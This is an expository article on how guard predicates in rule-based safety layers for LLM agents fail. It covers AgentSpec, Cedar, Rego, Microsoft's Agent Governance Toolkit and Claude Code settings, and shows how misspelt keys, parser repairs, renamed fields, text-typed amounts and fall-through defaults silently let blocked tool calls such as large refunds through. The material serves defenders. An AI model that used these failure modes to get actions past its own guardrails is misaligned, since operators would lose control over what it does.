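# Guard-predicate evaluation errors in rule-based safety layers for LLM agents

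## How a rule-based safety layer decides whether to stop an agent

A rule-based safety layer is a program that checks each action an AI agent proposes against a list of written rules and stops the actions that the rules forbid. Every rule contains a condition, called the guard predicate (guard for short), which the layer evaluates for the proposed action. If the guard is true, the rule applies. Guards are code, or something close to it, and can fail in the same ways. A guard may look up a field under a misspelt name, compare a number with text, or crash. In the strict sense, an evaluation error occurs when the evaluation fails and the guard yields neither true nor false. A defect can also make the guard return a wrong result without any error. If that result keeps a blocking rule from firing, the rule is silently disabled, meaning that it remains in the list and looks active but stops nothing.

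### Agents, tool calls and the point of interception

A large language model (LLM) produces text. An LLM agent uses such a model to choose actions and uses other software to carry them out. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes the agent as a loop: a user gives an instruction, the model plans an action from the current state, the action produces an observation, and the agent updates its state from the observation before planning again. The sequence of states and actions so far is the agent's trajectory.

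Most of the actions that matter here are tool calls. A tool is a function in another system, such as one that searches a database or pays out money. The model requests it by writing a short structured message with the tool's name and arguments. AWS's *Policy Overview* gives the example of a call to `RefundTool__process_refund` with order number 12345 and an amount of 450. A surrounding program called the orchestrator, rather than the model, reads the message and invokes the tool.

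AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that a model can invent a harmful action or mistake data for a command, but can affect the outside world only through the orchestrator. A safety check at that boundary therefore covers whatever the model comes up with. Prompt instructions offer no such boundary because, as Microsoft points out, they sit in the same stream of text as user input, retrieved documents and tool results, and nothing enforces them. Microsoft's *Securing MCP*, which covers the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, puts the check between the agent's intent and the tool server's execution. The check can allow the action, deny it or require approval.

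Implementations differ in how they intercept a tool call. AgentSpec, a rule language designed by Wang and colleagues, intercepts the function that runs the agent loop in LangChain, a widely used framework for building LLM applications. It can evaluate rules before an action executes, after the action produces an observation, and when the agent finishes its task. AWS routes tool traffic through a gateway and checks it there. Microsoft's newest specification defines eight points for checks, from the start of an agent session to its shutdown, including one immediately before a tool call. A refund needs a check at that point because a check after the call would be too late to stop the payment.

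### Trigger, guard and enforcement

AgentSpec shows the anatomy of a rule most plainly. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that has access to a user's bank account. The user asks it to send 100 dollars to Bob, who is her son, and the rule exists for the day when the agent picks some other Bob:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check
    !is_to_family_member
enforce
    user_inspection
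end
```

The trigger is the event that makes the layer evaluate the rule, here a proposed transfer. The lines under `check` form the guard. The exclamation mark means "not", so this guard is true when the recipient is not a family member. If the guard is true, the enforcement step applies, and the agent pauses while the user confirms or cancels.

In the rule grammar, a trigger can be a change of state, an impending action, the end of the task, or a domain-specific event, such as a robot's `pour` or a car's `red_light_detected`. The check holds zero or more predicates, each of them a constant, a domain-specific predicate, or the negation of a predicate. The enforcement holds one or more of four interventions: ask the user, have the LLM re-examine its plan, run a predefined action, or stop. The grammar has no "or", so an author who wants alternatives writes a second rule or puts the alternatives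 inside a predicate. A developer or a language model writes the predicates separately, as Python functions. The text of `@inspect_transfer` therefore doesn't show how `is_to_family_member` identifies family members, and many of the rule's possible errors are in that function.

Formally, a rule *r* consists of a triggering event, a set of predicates *P* and a sequence of enforcement functions. When the event occurs, given the user's input *u* and the trajectory τ, the rule counts as violated if and only if

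*p*(*u*, τ) = true for every *p* in *P*.

In AgentSpec, a rule is "violated" when its guard is true and enforcement follows. Every predicate must be true for this to happen, so a single predicate that wrongly returns false disables the whole rule. For example, one of the paper's rules for a coding agent stops programs that fetch material from an untrusted website and print it. It has one predicate for the web address and one for the printing. If the function that checks for printing misses a case, the rule does not stop the program, even if the other function recognised the address. A rule with an empty check has no predicates that could be false, so its guard is true at every trigger.

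Negating a predicate reverses the effect of its errors. If the family lookup wrongly returns "false" for the son, the negated guard becomes true and the user has to answer a needless question. If the lookup wrongly returns "true" for a stranger, the transfer goes ahead without a question. Another rule in the paper stops a household robot from pouring liquid unless the target is on a list of objects that may get wet, such as houseplants. If a houseplant is missing from that list, the robot can't water it, but the rule still stops the robot from pouring liquid on a laptop.

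The definition also assigns each predicate a Boolean value, so it covers only true and false. A Python function can also raise an exception or return nothing, and AgentSpec's semantics don't specify whether the enforcement should run in those cases. The documentation of Cedar, a policy language that AWS developed, lists three results for a policy (true, false and error) and specifies how the engine treats each one.

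When no AgentSpec rule fires, the agent carries out its planned action, and it can be hard to tell why no rule fired. Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 30 risky instructions in each of 25 categories and counted how often it planned to run Python and how often a rule fired. The agent planned to run code 28 times in the category "miss default case bug" and 30 times in "duplicate key in associative list", but no rule fired in either. A broken predicate would have produced the same result, so the researchers had to inspect the programs to establish that the agent had not produced these flaws and that the rules had correctly not fired.

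### The Agent Governance Toolkit and Cedar

Microsoft released its Agent Governance Toolkit as open-source software on 2 April 2026. According to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), the toolkit's policy engine intercepts every agent action before it runs and accepts rules in YAML (a plain text format for configuration files), Rego (the language of the general-purpose Open Policy Agent) and Cedar. The toolkit's next policy layer, which the *Agent Control Specification* describes as a public preview, adds the eight interception points and more verdicts, including escalation to a human approver.

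Cedar is an open-source language for authorization, which means deciding whether someone may act on a resource. Amazon uses it in Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service that controls agents' access to tools. The service became generally available on 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) reports that AWS has since previewed a service that drafts policies with a language model and deploys them to the AgentCore gateway once a team approves them.

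Neither system has a dedicated keyword for the trigger. A Cedar policy names the tool in the scope, at the start of the policy, and puts finer conditions after `when` or `unless`. Microsoft's draft *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026) defines each condition in the toolkit's YAML rules as a field, an operator and a value. The condition `tool_name eq execute_code` selects the tool, and a condition that tests an argument has the same form, so a mistake in a tool's name can be a mistake in the guard.

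### A refund of 900 and a refund of 100

Take a customer-service agent for an online shop. It has a refund tool, and the shop does not want it to pay out more than 500 on its own. In AgentSpec's notation the rule might look like this:

```
rule @limit_refund
trigger process_refund
check
    amount_greater_than(500)
enforce
    stop
end
```

A rule with a refund limit of 500 must deny a refund of 900 and allow one of 100. In AWS's service, the gateway receives the tool call together with a token that identifies the user. From these it builds a request containing the principal (the user), the action (the name of the tool), the resource (the gateway) and the context (the arguments of the call). The amount is at `context.input.amount`. The policy engine, the program that loads the rules and evaluates their guards, substitutes the value and compares 900 with 500. It combines the results of all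 the rules into a decision, which the gateway enforces if the operator has switched enforcement on. In log-only mode, which AWS offers for testing, the gateway would record the denial but let the refund through. The tool's name, the location of the amount and its type all have to match what the author of the rule assumed.

The rule above is restrictive because it blocks an action, or requires approval for it, when its guard is true. A permissive rule allows an action when its guard is true. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* uses a permissive rule for the refund limit, with a `permit` that applies to small amounts. Which form works depends on the default action, which is what the layer does when no rule applies. Cedar denies the agent's action by default, AgentSpec allows it, and the toolkit's draft specification also allows it unless the author changes the default.

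The same kind of wrong answer has opposite effects in the two arrangements:

| Rule and default action | Refund | Correct guard value and decision | Wrong guard value and decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive: deny if amount > 500; default allow | 900 | true, denied | false, **allowed** |
| Restrictive: deny if amount > 500; default allow | 100 | false, allowed | true, denied |
| Permissive: allow if amount ≤ 500; default deny | 100 | true, allowed | false, denied |
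| Permissive: allow if amount ≤ 500; default deny | 900 | false, denied | true, **allowed** |

A guard that reads a missing or misnamed field usually evaluates to false or fails altogether, and much less often evaluates to true by accident. The important contrast is therefore between the first and third rows. Under the permissive rule, a wrong "false" annoys a customer, who complains, so somebody will probably look into it. The same error under the restrictive rule loses the shop 900 without prompting a complaint.

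A default of deny removes this danger only if the permissive rules are narrow. Cedar's engine first looks for a `forbid` policy whose guard is true and denies if it finds one. Otherwise, it allows the action if the guard of a `permit` is true, and applies the default if none is. In one of AWS's examples, a `permit` covers refunds under 500 and a `forbid` excludes orders more than 90 days old. If the guard of the `forbid` is wrongly false for an old order, the `permit` allows a refund of 100 and the default is never applied. The toolkit's engine instead sorts the rules by priority and stops at the first one that matches, but a wrong "false" does similar harm. The decision passes to a rule of lower priority, then to any external policy engine that the operator has registered, and finally to the default action.

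Needless blocking is also harmful because it can keep an agent from completing safe tasks. Wang and colleagues tested a household robot agent with and without AgentSpec rules. Without the rules, it completed hazardous tasks in nine of ten hazard categories, including 78.57% of those in the breakage category. With the rules, it completed none, but its completion rate for safe tasks also fell, from 58.62% to 54.26%.

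### When the check itself fails

The default action applies when every guard has returned an answer and no rule applies. If the check itself crashes, the safety layer can either fail open (allow the action) or fail closed (block it). Microsoft's *Fail closed on policy evaluation errors* (2026), a design decision dated 10 April, compares the two approaches for the toolkit. Failing open is simpler and spares users false denials, but a single path that fails open can undermine every other control. Microsoft chose to deny the action on any unhandled exception.

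Sources use these terms differently. Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit* uses "fail-closed" for denying an action that matches no policy, although no check has failed. This looser usage obscures that an engine can fail closed and still allow actions by default, as in Microsoft's draft specification. If the refund guard crashes on the amount of 900, this engine denies the refund. But failing closed protects only against errors the engine can detect. If the guard wrongly returns "false", the engine finds no matching rule, applies the default and allows the refund.

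### Three ways for a rule to be wrong

A refund of 900 can get past the limit for several reasons, which need different fixes. One is an evaluation error in the strict sense, meaning that the guard fails to evaluate, for instance because the amount arrives as text and the engine cannot compare text with a number.

A guard can also evaluate without trouble but fail to express what its author meant. AWS's documentation states the requirement that refunds "are limited to $500 or less", then gives a policy whose guard is `amount < 500`. The policy therefore denies a refund of exactly $500, which the requirement allows. Because the policy permits requests that match its guard, the mistake blocks slightly too much. Such faults count as evaluation errors when they come from syntax or data handling, such as a wrong operator, a misspelt field, or an amount in cents where the author expected dollars,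 but not when the author's judgement was at fault. For example, AgentSpec's rule against unsafe deserialization (turning stored data back into live program objects, which can execute hidden code) fired on all 24 programs the coding agent planned to run in that category. The researchers inspected the programs, considered them all harmless, and let them proceed. The guard worked as written, but it is an open question whether its condition was sensible.

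Finally, the rule may be missing. If the shop's agent can also grant discounts but no rule covers them, there is no guard to evaluate incorrectly, so checking the existing guards won't reveal the gap. Finding it requires reviewing what the agent's tools can do.

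## Mistakes in writing and loading rules

A written rule can be missing from the rules that the policy engine consults. A parser first splits the rule file into tokens (words and symbols) and arranges them according to a grammar. The loader then turns the result into rule objects, fills in default values for whatever the author left out, and may validate the objects. A mistake at any of these steps can stop the loading, and then somebody has to fix the file before the agent runs. It can also let the agent start as usual with a weaker rule than the one in the file, or without the rule.

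### Syntax errors that the parser repairs

Wang and colleagues parse AgentSpec rules with ANTLR4, a program that generates a parser from a grammar. According to ANTLR's *Class DefaultErrorStrategy*, when a text violates the grammar, the parser by default reports the error, repairs the input if it can, and continues rather than rejecting the text. *Custom Syntax Error Recovery*, an older ANTLR wiki page, says this recovery is the default in every programming language in which ANTLR generates parsers.

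When an ANTLR parser meets a token that does not fit, it first checks the next token. If that one would fit, the parser deletes the current token and, according to a comment in a copy of ANTLR's source code hosted by Apache, moves on "as if all were ok". Otherwise, it checks whether the current token could follow the one it expected, and if so, it inserts the expected token. ANTLR gives the example `i=(3;`, which lacks a closing parenthesis. A semicolon may follow a closing parenthesis, so the parser adds the parenthesis and continues. If neither repair works, the parser skips tokens until it reaches one that can follow the construct it was parsing.

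For a compiler this is useful. The programmer sees several errors in one run, and the compiler still refuses to produce a program. A rule loader that goes on to use the repaired text is in a different position, because a repair can change what the rule means. Take a language with the grammar that Wang and colleagues publish, in which predicates simply follow one another, and an author who puts `||`, the symbol for "or" in many programming languages, between two of them:

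```
check
    request_untrusted_source || write_to_io
```

AgentSpec's grammar has no `||` symbol. Within a repeated element such as this list of predicates, ANTLR by default discards tokens until it finds one that can start another element or follow the list. Discarding the `||` leaves two predicates in a row, which AgentSpec joins with "and". A rule meant to fire on either condition then fires only when both hold. A lost negation does more damage. If someone writes `~is_to_family_member` instead of `!is_to_family_member` in the bank-transfer rule and the parser drops the unknown symbol, the rule fires on transfers to the son and lets transfers to strangers through.

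When the parser cannot repair a bigger mistake, it may skip ahead to the next `rule` keyword, which can lose most of the broken rule. The rules after that load normally. The loader may discard the remaining fragment or turn it into a rule with parts missing.

These examples combine ANTLR's default behaviour with AgentSpec's published grammar. They do not establish how AgentSpec itself behaves, because Wang and colleagues report using ANTLR4 but do not describe how they handle syntax errors. AgentSpec may well reject such a file. Any ANTLR-based loader can do this after the first error, because the parser reports its repairs to components called error listeners. ANTLR also provides `BailErrorStrategy`, which stops parsing at the first syntax error. An author who relies on the reports should reload the file after each correction, because the parser suppresses further messages while it recovers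 from an error, so one message can stand for several mistakes.

### "And" where the author meant "or"

No parser objects to a rule that is well formed but has the wrong logic. Wang and colleagues' rule about printing from untrusted websites combines `request_untrusted_source`, which looks for the address in an approved list, with `write_to_io`. The researchers wanted both conditions, because their concern was untrusted content that the program passes on. Now suppose a more cautious team wants the user to inspect every program that meets either condition, and lists the same two predicates:

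| Contacts an untrusted site | Outputs something | Rule as loaded ("and") | Rule as meant ("or") |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | user inspects | user inspects |
| yes | no | **program runs** | user inspects |
| no | yes | **program runs** | user inspects |
| no | no | program runs | program runs |

A rule that joins two predicates with "and" instead of "or" fires in one of the four true/false combinations instead of three. With *n* predicates, it fires in one of the 2ⁿ combinations instead of all but one, so with three predicates it fires in one of eight instead of seven. How many real actions it misses depends on how often each combination comes up.

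Each added predicate can only narrow the guard, so an author who adds one to make a restrictive rule stricter instead makes it fire less often. The grammar also accepts the constant `False` as a predicate. If an author adds it to disable a rule during testing and forgets to remove it, the rule loads without an error or warning but never fires.

The cautious team needs one rule per predicate:

```
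rule @inspect_untrusted_source
trigger PythonREPL
check
    request_untrusted_source
enforce
    user_inspection
end

rule @inspect_output
trigger PythonREPL
check
    write_to_io
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

Exemptions are an easy place to make this mistake. Suppose a bank agent may transfer money without asking only if the recipient is a family member and the amount is small. An author who wants a question in all other cases might negate both conditions and list them:

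```
check
    !is_to_family_member
    !is_small_amount
```

This rule triggers a question only for large transfers to strangers. Large transfers to the son and small transfers to strangers go through without one. The negation of "A and B" is "not A or not B" (one of De Morgan's laws), so the author again needs two rules. The listed version would be right if either condition alone were enough for the exemption.

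### A misspelt key in the Agent Governance Toolkit

In the Agent Governance Toolkit, one missing letter can remove a whole restriction. Besides conditional rules, Microsoft's draft specification of May 2026 defines a policy object, `GovernancePolicy`, with fixed settings such as allowed tools, forbidden text patterns and a maximum number of tool calls. The adapters that connect the toolkit to agent frameworks check these settings for every action they govern.

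Two clauses of the draft combine badly. When software loads a saved policy, it must silently ignore fields it does not know. And an empty `allowed_tools` list, which is also the default, permits every tool. Microsoft's *Tutorial 01 — Policy Engine* confirms the meaning of the empty list ("empty = all allowed") and does not mention unknown fields. Suppose the online shop runs a second agent that should only search and read:

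```
name: production
max_tool_calls: 5
allowed_tool:
  - web_search
  - read_file
```

The key should be `allowed_tools`. A loader that follows the draft does not recognise `allowed_tool`, so it drops the key with its two names and sets `allowed_tools` to the empty list. The draft requires validation when the policy object is built, but for this field validation only checks that every entry is a string, so an empty list passes.

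Later the agent proposes a refund through `process_refund`. The draft prescribes four checks in a fixed order. First, the policy does not require human approval. Second, the engine compares the tool's name with the list of allowed tools only if the list has entries, and here it is empty. Third, there are no forbidden patterns. Fourth, the agent has made fewer than five calls. The refund goes ahead. If the "s" had not been missing, the engine would have denied the refund at the second check.

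The other aids in the draft do not reliably expose the mistake. Microsoft's suggested `detect_conflicts()` function warns about contradictory settings, but none of its four listed warnings concerns an empty tool list. Microsoft's tutorial recommends `is_stricter_than()`, which compares two policies, for automated checks, but the draft's definition of "stricter" leaves out `allowed_tools`. The tutorial's sample production policy allows two tools, at most five calls and at most 2,048 tokens, and blocks three patterns. By the draft's definition, it is stricter than the default policy and would still be stricter if its tool list were removed. The tutorial's `diff()` function is more useful because its sample output shows a change in `allowed_tools`, but it helps only if somebody reads the output or a test checks that line.

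The same mechanism affects other keys, because each one that the loader ignores leaves a default in its place:

| Misspelt key | Value the author wrote | Value after loading | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| `allowed_tools` | two tools | empty list | every tool permitted |
| `blocked_patterns` | three patterns | empty list | no pattern blocked |
| `require_human_approval` | true | false | no approval needed |
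| `max_tool_calls` | 0, which disables tools | 10 | up to ten calls per request |
| `timeout_seconds` | 120 | 300 | agent may run longer |

The clause on unknown fields appears in the provisions for saving and loading `GovernancePolicy` objects. If an implementation also applies it to the files with conditional rules, a misspelt `rules` key produces a policy with no rules, and a misspelt `defaults` key turns a default of deny into allow. A misspelt `condition` key is easier to notice because every rule must have a name, a condition and an action, and a loader that enforces this requirement reports an error. Making a key mandatory is therefore a simple way to catch misspellings, although schema validation can also catch them in optional keys.

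Microsoft justifies the clause by forward compatibility, which lets an older engine load a file written for a newer version. That is a reasonable trade-off for settings that affect only display or logging. But if the new setting is a restriction, the older engine drops it even when the author has spelt it correctly. An engine could instead refuse files with unknown keys, but operators would then have to update engines before policies.

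An author who wants to forbid all tools may write `allowed_tools: []`, but under the draft this permits all of them. The setting that forbids them is `max_tool_calls: 0`. An AgentSpec rule with an empty check instead blocks too much, so users soon notice.

### Missing files and unreachable defaults

Under Microsoft's draft, a broken rule file and a missing one have opposite effects. The fail-closed requirement also covers errors during loading and parsing. But if the engine evaluates a single list of rules and has loaded no policy document, its default action must be allow. An indentation error in the shop's only rule file may block every action, and somebody will repair it within the hour. If the deployment script copies the file to the wrong folder and the engine reads an empty folder, the agent works normally without any rules.

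File names matter for the same reason. The tutorial's loader reads every file in a folder that ends in `.yaml` or `.yml`, so it skips `refunds.yaml.txt`. The toolkit can also search for policies folder by folder, from where the action takes place up to a root folder. In this mode, it looks only for `governance.yaml` and `governance.yml`, so a file called `policy.yaml` has no effect.

When the engine loads several files into a single list, it takes the default action from the first. Microsoft's tutorial has a production file that denies by default and a development file that allows by default. If an operator loads both in production and the development file comes first, actions that match no rule go ahead. A first file without a `defaults` section has the same effect, because the loader then sets the default to allow.

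A default of deny may never apply, even when it is in the right place. The tutorial's production file, `strict.yaml`, contains five rules that deny actions, for instance when the agent calls `run_shell` or has made more than five tool calls. A lower-priority rule applies the action `audit`, which in this toolkit permits an action and logs it, to every call whose tool name is not empty. Since the first match decides, every named tool call that gets past the five denials matches the audit rule and goes ahead. An author who trusts the default to stop unlisted tools would find that the shop's refund had been logged and paid. If the fourth rule misspelled `run_shell`, the audit rule would permit shell calls in the same way.

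The audit rule is not needed for logging under the draft, which requires an audit entry for every decision. Removing the rule would restore the default of deny, and the author would then have to add permissive rules for the tools the agent needs.

### Regular expressions that fail or never match

Many guards search text with regular expressions, a compact notation for patterns. The engine has to compile each pattern into a form it can run before using it, and this fails if the pattern has an error such as an unclosed bracket. Microsoft's draft requires such a failure to surface when the policy is being built rather than when the engine first tries to match the pattern.

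If the engine compiles patterns at construction, the author or the deployment script receives any error before the agent has done anything. If it compiles them only when needed, a defective pattern can go unnoticed for weeks because the engine may seldom reach the rule that contains it. When an action does reach that rule, an engine that fails closed starts denying legitimate actions in the middle of the agent's work, whereas code that catches the error and treats it as "no match" silently disables the rule. If a malformed pattern reaches evaluation, Microsoft requires a denial, an error mark in the audit entry and a log message.

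Compilation cannot detect a valid pattern that searches for the wrong thing. Microsoft's tutorial has a rule against commands that delete database tables, with this condition:

```
value: "(?i)(drop|delete|truncate)\\s+table"
```

YAML reads `\\s+` inside double quotes as `\s+`, which matches the space in `drop table`. Inside single quotes, YAML keeps both backslashes, so the pattern matches a literal backslash followed by one or more "s" characters. The pattern still compiles, but the rule no longer stops `drop table`.

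The `blocked_patterns` setting has a similar pitfall. The draft treats an entry as plain text unless the author labels it as a regular expression or a file-name pattern with wildcards. If an author lists `rm\s+-rf` without a label to block a command that deletes whole folders, the rule searches for exactly those characters and misses `rm -rf`. The unlabelled entry `*.exe` likewise matches only text that contains `*.exe` itself, asterisk included. Neither entry causes an error, because plain text needs no compilation. Testing each pattern with one input it should block would reveal all of these mistakes.

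### Rule files that coding agents ignored

Release notes and code changes from two coding agents show that loading errors of this kind reach users. Anthropic's Claude Code reads its permission rules from settings files in JSON, a strict text format for structured data. An allow rule lets a tool run without asking the user, an ask rule requires the user's approval first, and a deny rule blocks the tool.

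In April 2026, Anthropic fixed a Claude Code bug in which one outdated value made the entire settings file invalid, according to changelogs-info's *claude code*, a copy of the release notes. Any deny rules in the file would have stopped applying too, even if the outdated value had nothing to do with safety. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code skips a single malformed entry, such as one permission rule, keeps the rest of the file and displays a warning. If the file is not valid JSON, which a single trailing comma can cause, Claude Code shows a dialog with options to repair the file, exit, or continue without the broken settings.

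Skipping one entry does less damage than discarding a file, but the effect depends on the entry. If a malformed allow rule is skipped, the user has to answer more permission prompts, but if a deny rule is skipped, only the remaining rules apply to the tool it named. The main protection is then the warning, which appears only in interactive sessions. When a script starts Claude Code with `-p`, no dialog appears, and the agent skips broken personal or project files and continues. The operator has to run `claude doctor` separately to find out what is missing. Claude Code handles the settings that an organization imposes on its staff more strictly. It continues to enforce the valid entries, and for certain keys it falls back to a stricter value until somebody repairs the file.

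A correct file can also go unread if it is in the wrong place. Claude Code looks for a project's shared settings in the session's primary working directory. A team that keeps its rules at the top of a repository therefore has to start the agent there, because a session started in a subfolder does not load them. The `/status` command lists the files in use but does not show which file supplied each setting.

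Claude Code sometimes accepted an entry in its settings and then ignored it. It can delegate work to subagents, each with a list of tools it may not use. Until June 2026, an entry that excluded all tools of one MCP server, instead of naming them individually, had no effect. Matins (2026), which summarises release notes, describes such entries as "silently ignored". It also lists a security fix from about May for two settings that restrict network domains and readable file paths to an organization's own list. Claude Code had ignored these settings in a situation involving a second, higher-priority source of managed settings. The notes give about a line to each bug and don't report how many users it affected or whether an agent did anything harmful as a result.

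Since June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code has also warned at startup if a deny rule names an unknown tool, which makes misspellings easier to notice (Matins, 2026). The release that added this warning also lets deny rules use wildcards for tool names, including `*` for all tools, but rejects such wildcards in allow rules except for MCP tools. The stricter limit on allow rules makes sense because an overly broad wildcard there grants unwanted permission, whereas in a deny rule it causes needless blocking.

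An ignored allow rule is the milder problem. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (2026) describes a prompt that offered "Yes, and don't ask again" for tools that always require the user's participation. Choosing it wrote an allow rule that Claude Code ignored. Anthropic's August release no longer shows the option for those tools.

The configuration loader in the coding agent Crush could skip an invalid file. It loaded the current workspace's configuration file last, to give it the highest priority, but used it only if it merged successfully with the other settings. Klukas's *fix(config): individual errors on json parse* added tests and a check before the merge, so loading now ends with an error that names the file if it is not valid JSON. The loader still skips a file that is valid JSON but fails to merge, for example because a setting has the wrong type.

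In November 2026, Anthropic (2026) made two changes to handle missing or incomplete rule sets. The Code tab of its desktop application now shows a notice when the organization's remote settings have not loaded, which users previously had to infer from the agent's behaviour. When a cloud session moves to another machine and cannot take all its deny and ask rules along, Claude Code now also drops the session's allow rules. The user may have to approve some actions again, but the session does not keep its permissions after losing some of its restrictions.

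## Missing fields, wrong types and undefined results

A rule that loads correctly still depends on the data in each tool call. A developer may rename a field that the guard reads, an orchestrator may omit an optional field, or a number may arrive as text. The engine must still produce some result for the guard. When a field is missing, the Agent Governance Toolkit substitutes false and Cedar raises an error. Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent (OPA), has a separate result called "undefined".

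### A refund field with a new name

The online shop's restrictive rule denies refunds above 500. In the toolkit's YAML it looks like this:

```
- name: limit_refund
  condition:
    field: amount
    operator: gt
    value: 500
  action: deny
```

Here is the rule in Cedar:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount > 500 };
```

And in Rego:

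```
deny if input.amount > 500
```

Suppose the developer of the refund tool renames `amount` to `refund_amount`, and nobody updates the rules. The agent then proposes a refund of 900.

The toolkit evaluates the guard as false, as clause 5.2 of Microsoft's draft specification requires for every condition on a missing field. The clause also prohibits an error or exception. The rule does not fire, and the refund goes ahead unless another rule or a default of deny stops it. The audit log records an ordinary allowed action with no matching rule. The only clue is in that entry's copy of the call's data, where the 900 appears under its new name.

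Clause 5.2 has a practical advantage. A toolkit condition tests only one field, so a condition on the refund amount cannot also check that the call is to the refund tool. The engine therefore evaluates the rule for a web search too, which has no amount. If missing fields raised exceptions, an engine that fails closed would deny the search. However, the engine cannot distinguish a web search from a refund whose amount field has been renamed.

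Cedar raises an error when a guard reads a missing attribute, so the guard is neither true nor false. The engine reports the error but leaves the policy out of the decision. Web searches do not cause this error because the policy's scope names the refund tool, so Cedar evaluates the comparison only for that tool.

In Rego, the comparison is undefined. According to Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language*, any expression that refers to an undefined value is undefined. A Rego rule takes effect only if all its expressions are true, so `deny` is undefined too. But `deny` is also undefined for a correctly labelled refund of 100, because then the comparison is false. The program that queries OPA gets the same answer in both cases, so it can't tell a small refund from a missing field. Adding `default deny := false` doesn't help, because it turns both answers into false.

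A Rego rule can also fail because of a field that has nothing to do with its condition. Suppose the shop wants an explanation with each denial:

```
deny contains sprintf("%s exceeded the refund limit", [input.username]) if {
    input.amount > 500
}
```

If the call has no `username`, `sprintf` cannot build the message, and the rule does not deny the call, even for a refund of 900. The Open Policy Agent documentation describes this behaviour and recommends string interpolation, a newer notation that inserts a placeholder for the missing name so that the rule can still deny the call.

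### An amount that arrives as text

Suppose the field has its old name again, but the tool sends the text `"900"` instead of the number 900. Cedar's `>` operator accepts only numbers here, so the guard raises an error. But according to Cedar's documentation, `==` returns false without an error if its two sides have different types. If the shop forbids refunds on a disputed order with the condition `context.input.order == 12345`, and the order number arrives as text, the guard is false and the rule silently fails to apply.

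Rego can compare a number with text. Open Policy Agent's *Assignment and Equality* lists `>` as accepting values of any type and returning true or false. The source code of one Rego interpreter, Microsoft's *regorus 0.9.1*, orders null first, then booleans, numbers, text, arrays, objects and sets, so any text is greater than any number. The guard `"900" > 500` is true and the engine denies the refund, but `"100" > 500` is also true, so it denies small refunds as well.

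The same ordering is more dangerous in a rule that uses "less than". If the shop denies refunds to accounts less than 30 days old with `input.account_age < 30`, and the age arrives as text, the comparison is never true and the rule never fires. A rule that checks the refund amount also never fires if the amount arrives as a number but the author has put quotation marks around the limit, as in `input.amount > "500"`.

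If both the amount and the limit are text, Rego compares them character by character, which Octopus Deploy's introductory book *Exploring Rego* calls lexicographic order. With a limit of `"500"`, the rule blocks a refund of `"900"`, so a test with that amount passes. But the rule lets a refund of `"1000"` through, because 1 comes before 5.

Converting the amount first, with `to_number(input.amount) > 500`, handles `"900"` but not `"1,200"`, because of the comma. By default, a built-in function that encounters a runtime error evaluates to undefined, so the rule doesn't fire for this larger refund. Open Policy Agent (OPA) has a strict mode that turns such errors into exceptions and halts the evaluation, but the program that calls OPA has to enable it, and it isn't available for policies compiled to WebAssembly, a portable format for programs.

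Rego's compiler catches some type errors before any tool call. For example, it rejects `1 == "1"` because the two sides can never be equal. But according to Open Policy Agent's *rego_type_error*, the compiler has no type information for values that arrive with a call unless the policy author supplies a schema.

The toolkit has no common result for a refund of `"900"`. Clause 5.3 of Microsoft's draft rules out automatic conversion for all operators except `matches`, and leaves the comparison of incompatible types to each implementation. The only requirement is that the comparison must not raise an unhandled exception. The draft applies to versions of the toolkit in Python, TypeScript, Rust, .NET and Go, and these languages treat mixed types differently:

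- In Python, comparing `"900"` with 500 raises an exception. The programmer has to catch it and decide what the condition should return.
- TypeScript programs run as JavaScript, which converts the text to a number if the comparison reaches it unchecked. The guard is then true for `"900"` and false for `"100"`, as the shop's author intended, although the conversion conflicts with clause 5.3.
- Rust, Go and C#, the main .NET language, do not compile a direct comparison of text with a number. The programmer has to write separate code for this case.

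A Python programmer might catch the exception and return false. This satisfies clause 5.3 but bypasses the draft's fail-closed requirement, which applies to unhandled exceptions. The refund of 900 then goes ahead, but a version that returns true or denies the action would stop it. The toolkit's versions may handle this the same way, but the draft does not require them to. A company that uses the same YAML file with agents in two languages should test both with an amount in quotation marks.

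The `matches` operator avoids this problem by converting both sides to text before it searches for a pattern, but the conversion can differ between languages. Python converts the boolean true to `True`, and JavaScript converts it to `true`, so the pattern `^true$` matches only the JavaScript text unless the search ignores case. Microsoft requires case-insensitive searches for `blocked_patterns` but does not specify them for `matches`.

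A comparison can go wrong even when the value has a numeric type. Floating-point arithmetic has a special value, NaN ("not a number"), for results such as zero divided by zero. Neo4j's *Equality, ordering, and comparison of value types* specifies that in the Neo4j graph database, 1 is neither greater nor less than NaN, and most programming languages follow the same convention. JavaScript produces NaN when it converts `"900 EUR"` to a number, so the comparison with 500 is false and the restrictive rule doesn't fire.

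For the refund of 900, the guard `amount > 500` thus has these results:

| Engine | Field renamed | Amount arrives as `"900"` |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Governance Toolkit | false | depends on the implementation |
| Cedar | error | error |
| Rego | undefined | true in regorus, which also returns true for `"100"` |

When the field has a new name, none of the three guards fires.

### Negation and missing data

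Suppose a company wants to stop every agent except the one called "admin". An author might write this rule for the toolkit:

```
- name: admin_only
  condition:
    field: agent_id
    operator: ne
    value: admin
  action: deny
```

Microsoft illustrates the operator `ne` ("not equal") with the condition `agent_id ne "admin"`. If a call has no `agent_id`, clause 5.2 makes the condition false, so the rule does not fire and an unidentified agent gets past it, just as the administrator does. This can happen because Microsoft's format for tool-call requests lists `agent_id` as optional.

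Under clause 5.2, "equals admin" and "does not equal admin" are both false when the field is missing, although normally exactly one of them is true. The rule author can't add a rule for that case, because none of the nine operators tests whether a field exists. `agent_id eq null` also fails, since the draft treats null as a missing field. A safer design is to deny by default and allow actions if `agent_id eq "admin"`. The engine stops at the first matching rule, so rules that also apply to the administrator, such as the refund limit, need a higher priority than this allow rule.

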